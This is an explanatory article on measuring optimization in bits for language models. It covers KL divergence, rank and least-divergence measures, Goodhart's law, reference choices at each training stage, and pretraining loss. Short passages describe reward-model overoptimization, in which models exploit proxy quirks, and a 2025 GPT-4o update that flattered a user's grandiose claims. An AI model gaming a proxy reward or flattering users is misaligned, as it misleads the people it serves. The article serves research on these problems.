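# Measuring optimization pressure in bits across AI systems and training stages

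## What it means to measure optimization in bits

Optimization, in the broad sense common in AI research, is any process that makes otherwise rare outcomes likely. A company that trains a chatbot until people rate its answers highly is optimizing those answers. So is a user who asks the same chatbot for a hundred answers and keeps the best. Both get better answers than the chatbot usually gives, but their methods differ, and it isn't obvious whether a single number could express how much each optimized. Computing time is a poor measure, since the same amount of it can change a model a lot or very little. Another approach is to measure how improbable the results would have been without the optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed expressing that improbability in bits, the unit of information theory. For language models, researchers mostly use a related quantity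 called KL divergence.

### Policies and reference distributions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a given prompt.

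*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two such policies on the same prompt, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only learned to continue text, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about senators, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training that model further, answers in two sentences and stops. Either model could in principle have produced the other's reply, but the extra training changed how likely each reply was.

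An amount of optimization is always relative to a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes or outputs before, or without, the optimization in question. For a chatbot, the reference is usually an earlier version of the same model. The essay *Draft: Introduction to Optimization* (2023) shows why the choice of reference matters, using the example of space probes that land all over a cloud-covered planet, then roll toward one another and gather in a few places. An observer who knows only that the planet is round would find this wildly improbable, while one who knows that craters cover the surface would expect it. The two observers would therefore calculate very different numbers of bits for the same behavior.

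### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that serve people well. How well an answer does this is the true reward, which no program can compute. So developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those judgments, and optimize the chatbot to increase the reward model's score, called the proxy reward.

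Researchers who study how proxies fail need a true reward they can calculate, so they often define one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) defined the true reward as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model in place of human judges because large numbers of human labels would have cost too much. They then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. This setup is good enough for observing how a proxy diverges from its target, though human judgment may not behave in quite the same way.

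Proxies often diverge from their targets, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among language models, Lambert lists long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model. In a better-known case from April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data can produce this kind of behavior if it favors sounding supportive over being accurate.

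This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Here the model really does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy only approximates the goal. The gap between them matters more as optimization gets stronger, which is why it is useful to measure how strong the optimization is.

### Bits and nats

The probability of getting a good outcome by chance can be extremely small. In Yudkowsky's example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms make such small probabilities easier to handle. If eight equally likely outcomes are ranked from worst to best, landing in the top half takes one bit of optimization, landing in the top quarter takes two, and hitting the single best outcome takes three. Each further bit halves the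 probability. Twenty bits correspond to about one chance in a million, and forty to about one in a trillion.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is a better reason to use them than keeping the numbers to a manageable size. Two independent one-in-eight successes have a joint probability of one in 64, and three bits plus three bits is six bits, so two equal feats count as twice one feat. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, argued for a logarithmic measure of information on similar grounds, because two punched cards should have twice the storage capacity of one even though the number of messages they can hold is the square of what one card can hold. (Shannon credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.) The same property is useful for language models. The probability of a reply is a long product over its tokens, so software can compute the logarithm of that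 probability by adding one term per token.

Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and logarithms to base *e* (about 2.718) give nats, which Shannon called natural units. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The choice of unit doesn't change the substance, but machine-learning papers mostly use nats, and mistaking them for bits causes an error of a factor of 1.44. In the largest selection experiment that Gao and colleagues ran, which kept the best of 60,000 replies to a prompt, the divergence was roughly 10 nats, or 14.4 bits.

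### KL divergence

A policy produces many different outputs, some of which the optimization made more likely and some less, so a measure for the whole policy has to be an average. Take one output and divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the reference. This is the likelihood ratio. Take the logarithm, and then average over the outputs that the optimized policy produces. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951:

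$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P* is the optimized policy, *Q* is the reference, and *x* runs over every possible output.

A coin is enough to see it work. The reference is a fair coin, and someone bends it so that it lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.8 is 0.848. Tails is only 0.2 times as likely, which gives −2.322. Weighting each figure by how often the bent coin produces that result:

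$$0.9 \times 0.848 \;-\; 0.1 \times 2.322 \;=\; 0.763 - 0.232 \;=\; 0.531$$

Moving from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time takes 0.53 bits of optimization, or 0.37 nats. Moving to a coin that always lands heads takes exactly one bit. A single output can contribute a negative amount, as tails does for the 90% coin, but the average is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

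Recording the bent coin's flips in a code designed for a fair coin takes, on average, 0.53 bits per flip more than necessary. For AI models, it is probably more useful to interpret the 0.53 bits as evidence. Each flip of the bent coin supplies on average 0.53 bits of evidence that the coin is bent rather than fair. Ten flips supply about 5.3 bits, which typically shifts the odds by a factor of 40. Under this interpretation, KL divergence measures how quickly an observer who sees only outputs could tell the optimized model from its reference.

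The order of the two distributions matters. If the 90/10 coin is the reference and the fair coin is the result, the same formula gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. KL is therefore not a true distance, though researchers often call it one. Work on language models usually puts the optimized policy first, which many papers call the reverse KL. This order averages over the policy's own outputs, so the value rises steeply when the policy often produces outputs that were rare under the reference. It responds much less to outputs the policy has stopped producing. For example, a fair coin changed to always land heads loses half of its former outcomes, but the divergence is only one bit.

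In the other direction, the divergence has no upper limit. If the reference is a coin that always lands heads and the policy lands tails one time in a million, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The same happens whenever a policy does something its reference never does, however rarely. Language models mostly avoid this because they give every token a probability above zero, but the problem returns if software removes unlikely tokens from the reference before sampling.

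### The stages at which a language model is optimized

In pretraining, the model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, like the Llama model that produced rambling text about 2006.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective, until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

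In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model built from human preferences, or a program that checks for a definite result, such as the correct solution to a math problem.

Selecting among a model's outputs at the time of use does not change the model. The standard method is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selected outputs still follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary outputs, so their KL divergence from the model is well defined.

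Real pipelines are more complicated than this list. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe became the template, went through one round each of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds, and some developers now train specialist models separately and then merge their skills into one model. The stages also use very different amounts of compute. For R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning and 2.8 million on pretraining the base model. GPU hours don't measure how far the model's outputs moved at either stage.

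### Why anyone would want the number

One reason to measure optimization is to predict when a proxy will stop working. To learn how far developers can safely optimize against a learned reward model, Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the divergence from the starting policy. The true reward rises at first and later falls. A developer who knew the shape of that curve in advance would know roughly where to stop.

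Developers already use a cruder version of this idea. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective as the learned reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy diverges from the reference. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. According to Lambert, researchers also talk of spending a "KL budget", and they monitor the KL divergence during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

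Equal KL divergence under two methods need not mean equal optimization, or equal risk of overoptimization, the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the true reward and to start lowering it. This complicates comparisons like the one in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which plots reward against KL divergence for several methods and prefers whichever gains more reward for less divergence. The paper treats divergence as a rough stand-in for both lost capabilities and overoptimization.

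Nobody can test every update to every model from scratch, so evaluators have to choose which models to examine closely. If a new version is very close to one they have already examined, the old results might still hold. Some encouraging evidence comes from 2026 work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, recounted by Lambert, which fine-tuned models on new tasks and checked how much of their old skill the models had lost. The amount of skill lost closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models (R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They put the original model first in the formula, so their figures can't be used interchangeably with those that put the policy first.

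Forgetting is diffuse damage, though, and the changes that worry evaluators most may be narrow. Gao and colleagues point out that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could alter a model's behavior substantially with very little divergence. An evaluator who approved every model with low divergence would miss these changes.

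## Choosing a definition of optimization in bits

KL divergence is one of several ways to express optimization in bits, and the alternatives give different results even in simple cases. Suppose a program picks one of three apartments, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the person who is moving. Without optimization, it would pick each with probability one third, for an average value of 2.33. A steady version of the program always picks the apartment worth 3. A gambling version tosses a fair coin to pick either the best or the worst, and its average of 2 is lower than that of picking at random. The values come from *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), an attempt to work out which properties a good measure could have.

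### The rank measure

Yudkowsky's measure needs a reference distribution *Q* and an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best. The score of an outcome *x* is minus the logarithm of the reference probability of doing at least as well:

$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{y \sim Q}\,[\,y \text{ is at least as good as } x\,]$$

The second best of eight equally likely outcomes therefore scores 2 bits. Outcomes that tie with the one achieved count as at least as good. Someone who flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible gets 3 bits for three heads but only 1 bit for two, since half of all sequences contain two or more heads. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the predecessor to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, scores a process by averaging the bits over the outcomes it produces.

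This average has an awkward zero point. Suppose nothing is optimizing, and the outcome is simply a draw from a continuous reference distribution. The probability of doing at least as well as that draw is then itself a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score is

$$\int_0^1 -\log_2 u \; du = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits.}$$

So a process that does nothing scores one nat, or about 1.44 bits. The offset is smaller when there are few outcomes; it is 1.09 bits for eight equally likely ones. A footnote in Alex Altair's *Draft* puts the "default" amount of optimization at one bit, the median for an unoptimized draw, and suggests that an average state ought to score zero. Altair therefore takes the difference between two states, so that a system that doesn't change scores zero. A second *Draft* in the series also subtracts the average change over a range of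 starting states, because some systems move up the ordering by themselves. The offset is nearly half the total for a process that scores 3 bits, but it hardly matters for one that scores 40.

A bigger problem is that the rank measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The steady program gets 0.58 bits, because two apartments in three are at least as good as its choice. The gambling program gets 1.58 bits when it picks the best apartment and zero when it picks the worst, for an average of 0.79. It scores higher than the steady program even though it leaves its user worse off than chance would. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the same issue about AI, noting that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that an AI that found it would not be something to fear.

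The natural repair is to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries basing the score on the share of the reference's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome up, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The apartment worth 3 then scores zero bits, because it and the better one account for all the value above the worst. Adding a fourth apartment, worth −1,000, that nobody would ever be shown raises the score to 0.58 bits, even though an outcome that cannot happen shouldn't change the score. The post describes the score as falling toward zero in such cases, but working through the formula gives the original rank measure instead.

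In the discussion under that post, Altair argues that the repair isn't needed, because only an agent choosing between gambles has to know how much better one outcome is than another. Natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, just move up an ordering. This seems right for optimization in general, but less helpful for language models. Developers train them to raise an average reward, and the sizes of the rewards affect which policy results. An ordering also doesn't allow averages, which are hard to do without. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that someone who has only an ordering can summarize a series of states by its worst, its median or some other quantile. It suggests measures like Altair's as a way out, since they turn ranks into numbers.

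*Measuring Optimization Power* interprets bits as how much the outcome would surprise an observer if there were no optimizer, and so treats a high score as strong evidence that there is one. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter wanted to use the likelihood ratio instead, which compares the probability of the actual event with an optimizer to its probability without one. The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence.

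### Plain KL divergence

KL divergence is zero for an unoptimized process, as it should be, because such a process doesn't differ from its reference. It also doesn't require a ranking of outputs, which helps when nobody can write down what the outputs are supposed to achieve. But it counts every change, whether or not the change serves a goal. A program that always picks the worst apartment has a divergence of 1.58 bits, the same as one that always picks the best. The steady program also has a divergence of 1.58 bits, and the gambling program has 0.58.

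The same would happen with a chatbot that learned to open every reply with a rare phrase. Its divergence from the earlier model would be large even if the phrase made no difference to users or to the reward model's scores. Plain KL therefore measures how much a policy changed. Reading it as an amount of optimization requires assuming that most of the change was useful.

### Utility as description length

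*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) uses data compression to bring the goal into the calculation. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter *e*. A code designed for a distribution *M* uses −log₂ *M*(*x*) bits to describe the outcome *x*. Wentworth chooses *M* to reflect what someone wants rather than what is likely. If *M* gives high probability to finished houses, a world with a house takes fewer bits to describe than a world with piles of lumber, so building the house makes the world more compressible under that code.

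This works for any utility function *u* on a finite set of outcomes. Choose a positive number α and let

$$M(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}}, \qquad -\log_2 M(x) = -\alpha\, u(x) + \log_2 \sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}.$$

The last term is the same for every outcome, so each additional unit of utility shortens the description by α bits. Maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the average description length. That average equals the entropy of the actual outcomes (how unpredictable they are) plus their KL divergence from *M*. An optimizer reduces this divergence because it is measured from a goal, whereas the other measures use divergence from a starting point, which an optimizer increases.

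The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't supply a unit, because nothing in the person's preferences determines α. With α set to 1, the steady program saves 0.67 bits compared with random picking, which equals its gain in expected utility. Multiplying the three values by ten would leave all the person's choices unchanged but raise the saving to 6.7 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the translation is not a useful way to measure optimization power. One commenter replied that real systems probably choose better options more often without always choosing the best, in which case the scale would mean something. In response, someone asked where the scale comes from. When developers train a model with a KL penalty, they choose the scale themselves.

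### The least-divergence measure

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe, keeps KL divergence but charges only for the part that the result required. It looks at every distribution that would do at least as well on average and takes the one closest to the reference. For a policy *P* and a reward *r*:

$$\min_{P'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P'}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P}[r]$$

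They call any divergence beyond this "wasted motion". The steady program's score falls from 1.58 bits to 0.12, because picking the three apartments with probabilities of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48 also gives an average of 3. Most of the program's divergence came from making its choice certain, which doesn't raise the average. The gambling program scores zero, because picking at random already does better. For such cases, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative part, equal to the least divergence needed to get back to a result as good as the reference.

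Their post takes the divergence in the opposite direction, with the reference first. In a commenter's example, a room would be tidy with probability 1 in 2,048 without a robot and is always tidy with one. The rank measure and the formula above both give 11 bits. With the reference first, the answer is infinite, because the reference sometimes leaves the room untidy and the robot never does. Work on language models puts the policy first, which also gives a more sensible number for processes that succeed reliably.

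### The cheapest ways to improve on a reference

Two short derivations connect these definitions to each other and to the way developers train models.

A quantilizer, a proposed design for cautious AI systems, chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of the reference's outputs, as ranked by some score, and keeps their original relative probabilities. Each output in that group becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other output has probability zero, so the KL divergence from the reference is exactly log₂(1/*q*) bits. Choosing from the top thousandth gives a divergence of about 10 bits. No policy that always chooses from the top fraction can have a lower divergence, because changing the relative probabilities within the group only adds to it. For a continuous reference, the quantilizer's average rank score is log₂(1/*q*) + 1.44 bits. The rank measure and KL divergence therefore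 agree here, apart from the 1.44 bits (one nat) that the reference itself scores on average.

Cutting off everything below a threshold is the cheapest way to guarantee a high score, but it isn't the cheapest way to raise the average. For that, the best method is to multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$P_\lambda(x) = \frac{Q(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}$$

where λ is positive and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take any policy *P* and split its divergence from the reference, this time in nats:

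$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\lambda) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[r] - \ln Z$$

When λ is set so that *P*<sub>λ</sub> has the required average reward, the last two terms are the same for every policy with that average. The remaining term is never negative and is zero only when *P* equals *P*<sub>λ</sub>, so the reweighted reference has the smallest divergence from the original reference among these policies. A policy with a higher average also exceeds this minimum. For any other policy with the required average, the wasted divergence is the amount above the minimum, which equals the policy's divergence from the reweighted reference.

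If rewards under the reference follow a bell curve, raising the average by two standard deviations takes 2.9 bits of divergence with exponential reweighting and 4.1 bits with a cutoff. In this case, the divergence under reweighting grows with the square of the improvement.

Training with a KL penalty aims at the same reweighted distribution. The objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Putting the equation above into that objective, with λ equal to 1/β, gives

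$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{1/\beta})$$

which is largest when *P* is the reweighted reference. Training that reached its optimum would waste nothing, and its plain KL divergence would equal its least-divergence score. Real training stops short of the optimum and changes other things along the way. A measured KL divergence is therefore an upper limit on how much optimization the policy's average reward required. The reward here is the proxy reward, so even a policy with no waste may have spent its bits on something nobody wanted.

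The formula also sets the scale that Wentworth's translation left open. Wentworth's *M* is the exponential reweighting of a uniform reference. In training, an increase in reward of size β multiplies an output's relative probability by *e*, so β is the amount of reward equivalent to one nat. This connection would no longer hold if the reference came first in the divergence, as it does in the original post. The distribution with the smallest divergence for a given expected reward would then divide each reference probability by a linear function of the reward, which is not the optimum of training with the usual penalty.

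### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to know whether a measure could do for utility functions what Shannon's did for probabilities. They wrote down six formal requirements:

- Continuity: small changes in the reference, the results or the utilities change the score only slightly.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
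- Translation: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero: the score is zero whenever expected utility is the same as under the reference.
- Strict monotonicity: a result with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: choosing at random between two processes scores the matching average of their scores.

Each looks reasonable, but together they permit very little. Convex-linearity means that the score of a process is the average of some score *f*(*x*) for its individual outcomes. By strict monotonicity, averages of *f* rank all gambles exactly as averages of *u* do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two functions can do this only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so *f* = *au* + *b* for some positive *a*. The zero requirement then fixes *b*, which leaves

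$$\text{score} = a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u]\big).$$

This is the gain in expected utility in some unit. The unit may depend on the reference and on the utility function, and the scaling and translation requirements say that it has to adjust when someone rewrites the utilities in other numbers. One choice is to divide the gain by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A commenter on the earlier post suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the reference, which gives the tidying robot about 45 standard deviations. These are usable measures of improvement, but they don't count bits in any interesting sense. (Strictly, the requirements also have to exclude a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking any utility function toward indifference would have to leave the score unchanged, by scaling, and bring it to zero, by continuity.)

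MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be interesting and "not weird", and in particular that it not just repeat expected utility. They treat the result as only moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven, since a clever choice of unit might still produce one that does. Each measure in the table below fails at least one of the six formal requirements. The table omits exceptions that arise only when some probability is exactly zero.

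| Measure | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| Rank measure | Continuity, zero, strict monotonicity |
| Rank measure weighted by utility | Continuity, zero, strict monotonicity |
| Plain KL divergence | Zero, strict monotonicity, convex-linearity |
| Description length saved, with α fixed | Scaling |
| Gain divided by the size of the reference's expected utility (based on a 2012 proposal by Altair) | Translation |
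| Least-divergence measure | Convex-linearity |

The rank measure fails continuity because of ties. If the apartment worth 3 became steadily more attractive, the score for picking the best one would stay at 1.58 bits until the two were tied, then drop abruptly to 0.58.

Convex-linearity is probably the easiest of the six to do without. A robot that tidies the room only half the time scores 4.5 bits on the least-divergence measure, where convex-linearity would require about 5.5, and the lower score isn't obviously wrong. But the least-divergence measure gives no score for a single outcome. In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. The least-divergence measure has a counterpart to that entropy but none to the information in each message. It can therefore measure how much optimization went into a chatbot's policy, but not how much went into one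 particular reply.

Strict monotonicity is also questionable. It makes sense if the score should reflect how good a result is, but if the score should reflect how hard the result was to achieve, there is no reason for a rare result of little value to score below an easy one of greater value.

None of the six requires that the bits from independent feats add up, which was one of Shannon's main reasons for using logarithms. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest this requirement as the starting point for further work. Plain KL divergence adds up in this way, but the least-divergence measure does not always, because the lowest-divergence way to earn a given total reward over two tasks may be to do more on one and less on the other.

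### Objections to the baseline

Nearly all of these measures compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and several writers doubt that this baseline is well defined. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimization, one compares the arrival with what random turns would have produced. But the visitor never believed the turns were random in that sense, and expected to reach the airport whichever way the car turned because a competent friend was driving. To compute the baseline, the visitor has to ignore what they know about the driver but keep everything else they know, including the streets and the car. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this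 would already need a way to detect agents. If so, the measure can be used to check agents that someone has already located, but not to find them.

Garrett Baker raised a related worry under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The more someone knows about how a system works, the less its results should surprise them, so a programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would seem to measure no optimization. Altair replies that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer, so knowing that there is one doesn't affect it. The tidying robot's 11 bits, for example, depend only on beliefs about the room without the robot, and the score rises with greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy. Baker also complained that surprise is a strange thing to build a definition on. Altair answers that surprise is only a measure, just as objects have length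 but aren't defined as things that have length.

Another reply in that discussion suggests running an experiment instead of relying on an imaginary world. The experimenter messes up the room the same way twice but puts the robot in only once. This approach works unusually well for language models because the earlier model usually still exists and can be run on the same prompts, although someone still has to choose which earlier model to use. Demski's problem is much harder for a person or an economy, where no copy without the optimizer is available.

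Another objection is that the measure ignores how difficult the environment made the task. A commenter imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the rank measure gives vastly more bits to the first. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. One could build this into the reference by making tacos less likely in deserts, but the commenter replied that working out those probabilities is "the entire problem". A reader had raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky in 2008, comparing an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If the two spots are equally rare, they get equal bits, though the second search seems more impressive. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which the measure was never meant to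 capture. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using "power" for the rarity of the result and "effort" or "pressure" for the work the search takes. But many papers on language models use "optimization pressure" for the divergence, so readers can't tell from the word alone which of the two an author has measured.

Altair answers that optimization belongs to a whole system, with no built-in line between an agent and its environment. The button, the presser and the world together moved a long way up the ordering, and the bits measure that movement. Further tests are needed to find out which part was responsible. The second *Draft* proposes changing one part of the system at a time and running it again. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, one could flip each cell near a pattern that emits a stream of moving shapes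 and count how many shapes still appear. If flipping a cell destroys the stream, that cell was part of the optimizer. Similarly, one could put the button-presser in a room without buttons. These tests are reasonable, but they show that the number of bits alone is a poor guide to what the same optimizer would achieve elsewhere.

The ordering can be as arbitrary as the baseline. Any process looks like a powerful optimizer if someone decides afterward that its outcome was the goal, a problem Altair discusses in a further *Draft*. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and an ordering that ranks that sequence highest credits the flips with 30 bits of optimization. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed counting the bits needed to describe the goal against that score. Describing a typical sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, which cancels the score, whereas "all heads" has a short description.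 This problem seldom arises for a trained model because the developers fixed the reward before training began.

Some researchers have tried to define optimization without reference to an observer. Altair has suggested basing it on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given state, because an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water regardless of what anyone believes about it. Daniel C develops a similar idea in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, drawing on work with Aram Ebtekar. In the usual theory, the entropy of a machine's memory depends on an observer's probabilities, which seems wrong if entropy is supposed to determine how much work the machine can still do. Replacing entropy with the length of the shortest description leaves only a dependence on the choice of computer, which Daniel C considers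 small in practice. However, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A short description also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an empty room has a shorter description than a tidy one.

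## Choosing the reference distribution at each training stage

A KL divergence can be interpreted only if its reference distribution is stated. Suppose a base model answers half the questions people give it and follows the rest with more questions, as a web page might. Supervised fine-tuning raises the share it answers to 90%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 99%. If only this behavior is measured, the developer could truthfully report the final model's divergence as 0.10 bits from the fine-tuned model or 0.92 bits from the base model.

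### Candidate references

The crudest reference is random text, in which every token is equally likely at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position adds log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits to the divergence, minus the entropy of the policy's choice at that position. The total therefore depends only on how predictable the policy is. A broken model that responds to every prompt by repeating one token 100 times has a divergence of 1,661 bits, which is higher than that of any model whose 100-token replies vary at all.

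The pretrained model is a more informative reference. Divergence from it reflects everything developers did after pretraining, including changes of format. The Llama model that rambled about 2006 would rarely have written two sentences and stopped, so part of a chatbot's divergence from its base model comes from learning to behave like a chatbot.

For reinforcement learning, developers usually choose the model that the stage starts from as the reference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the typical reference as a frozen copy of the policy, made after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The training software runs this copy on every reply the policy generates to compute the probability the copy assigns to each token. Not updating the copy saves computation, but running it can still take a lot of compute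 at scale.

This choice has a statistical justification. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. The fine-tuned model usually wrote the replies in that data, so the reward model's scores are less reliable on replies that the fine-tuned model would almost never write.

In some methods, the reference also helps determine what counts as a good reply. Direct preference optimization trains a policy on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the policy's implicit reward for a reply is β times the log of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. If the policy gives two replies the same probability, the reply that is less likely under the reference gets the higher implicit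 reward. A different reference could reverse the order without any change to the policy. The implicit reward is also poorly calibrated for replies that the reference almost never produces.

The remaining candidates are the previous checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in the same training run) and the previous release. Divergence from the previous checkpoint shows how fast the model is changing, which helps catch a run that has suddenly gone wrong. Divergence from the previous release measures how much the model has changed for users, but if the two releases come from different base models, it also includes changes from pretraining.

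### Pretraining loss in bits

Pretraining has no earlier trained model to serve as a reference, but developers already track it with a number in nats, the loss per token. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text it hasn't trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) equates this loss with the "log-perplexity" that OpenAI reports.

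A difference between two losses is a gain in bits. Let *T* be the distribution of real text, *Q* a crude predictor and *P* a better one. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}[-\log_2 Q(x)]}_{\text{loss of } Q} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}[-\log_2 P(x)]}_{\text{loss of } P} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average number of bits the better predictor saves in describing the text. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 100,000 tokens has a loss of 16.6 bits per token, so a model with a loss of 1.1 bits saves 15.5 bits per token.

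In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity data for its base models going back to GPT-3.5. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives approximate values of 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By about 0.76 nats, models were solving one long-open mathematical problem after another. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is 0.33 bits per token, or about 330 bits over a file of 1,000 tokens. Measured from random text, the total gain at 0.76 nats is 15.5 bits per token, and GPT-3.5 already accounts for 15.2 of those bits.

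*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, reports the loss of 13 base models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these values and found that the loss fell by 0.022 nats per token a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The number of bits needed to encode a 1,000-token file therefore fell by about 32 a year before the change and about 225 a year after it.

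These bits look like the ones in a KL divergence, since both come from averaging the log of a likelihood ratio. But a KL divergence averages over what the model writes, whereas the loss averages over text that already exists. Suppose the text consists of flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the crude predictor assumes the coin is fair:

| Predicted chance of heads | Bits gained per flip | Divergence from the fair-coin predictor |
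|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The two columns agree when the predictor matches the coin exactly. An overconfident predictor has moved further from the reference but gained less. A falling loss therefore shows that the model fits the data better, but it doesn't measure the model's divergence from its predecessor.

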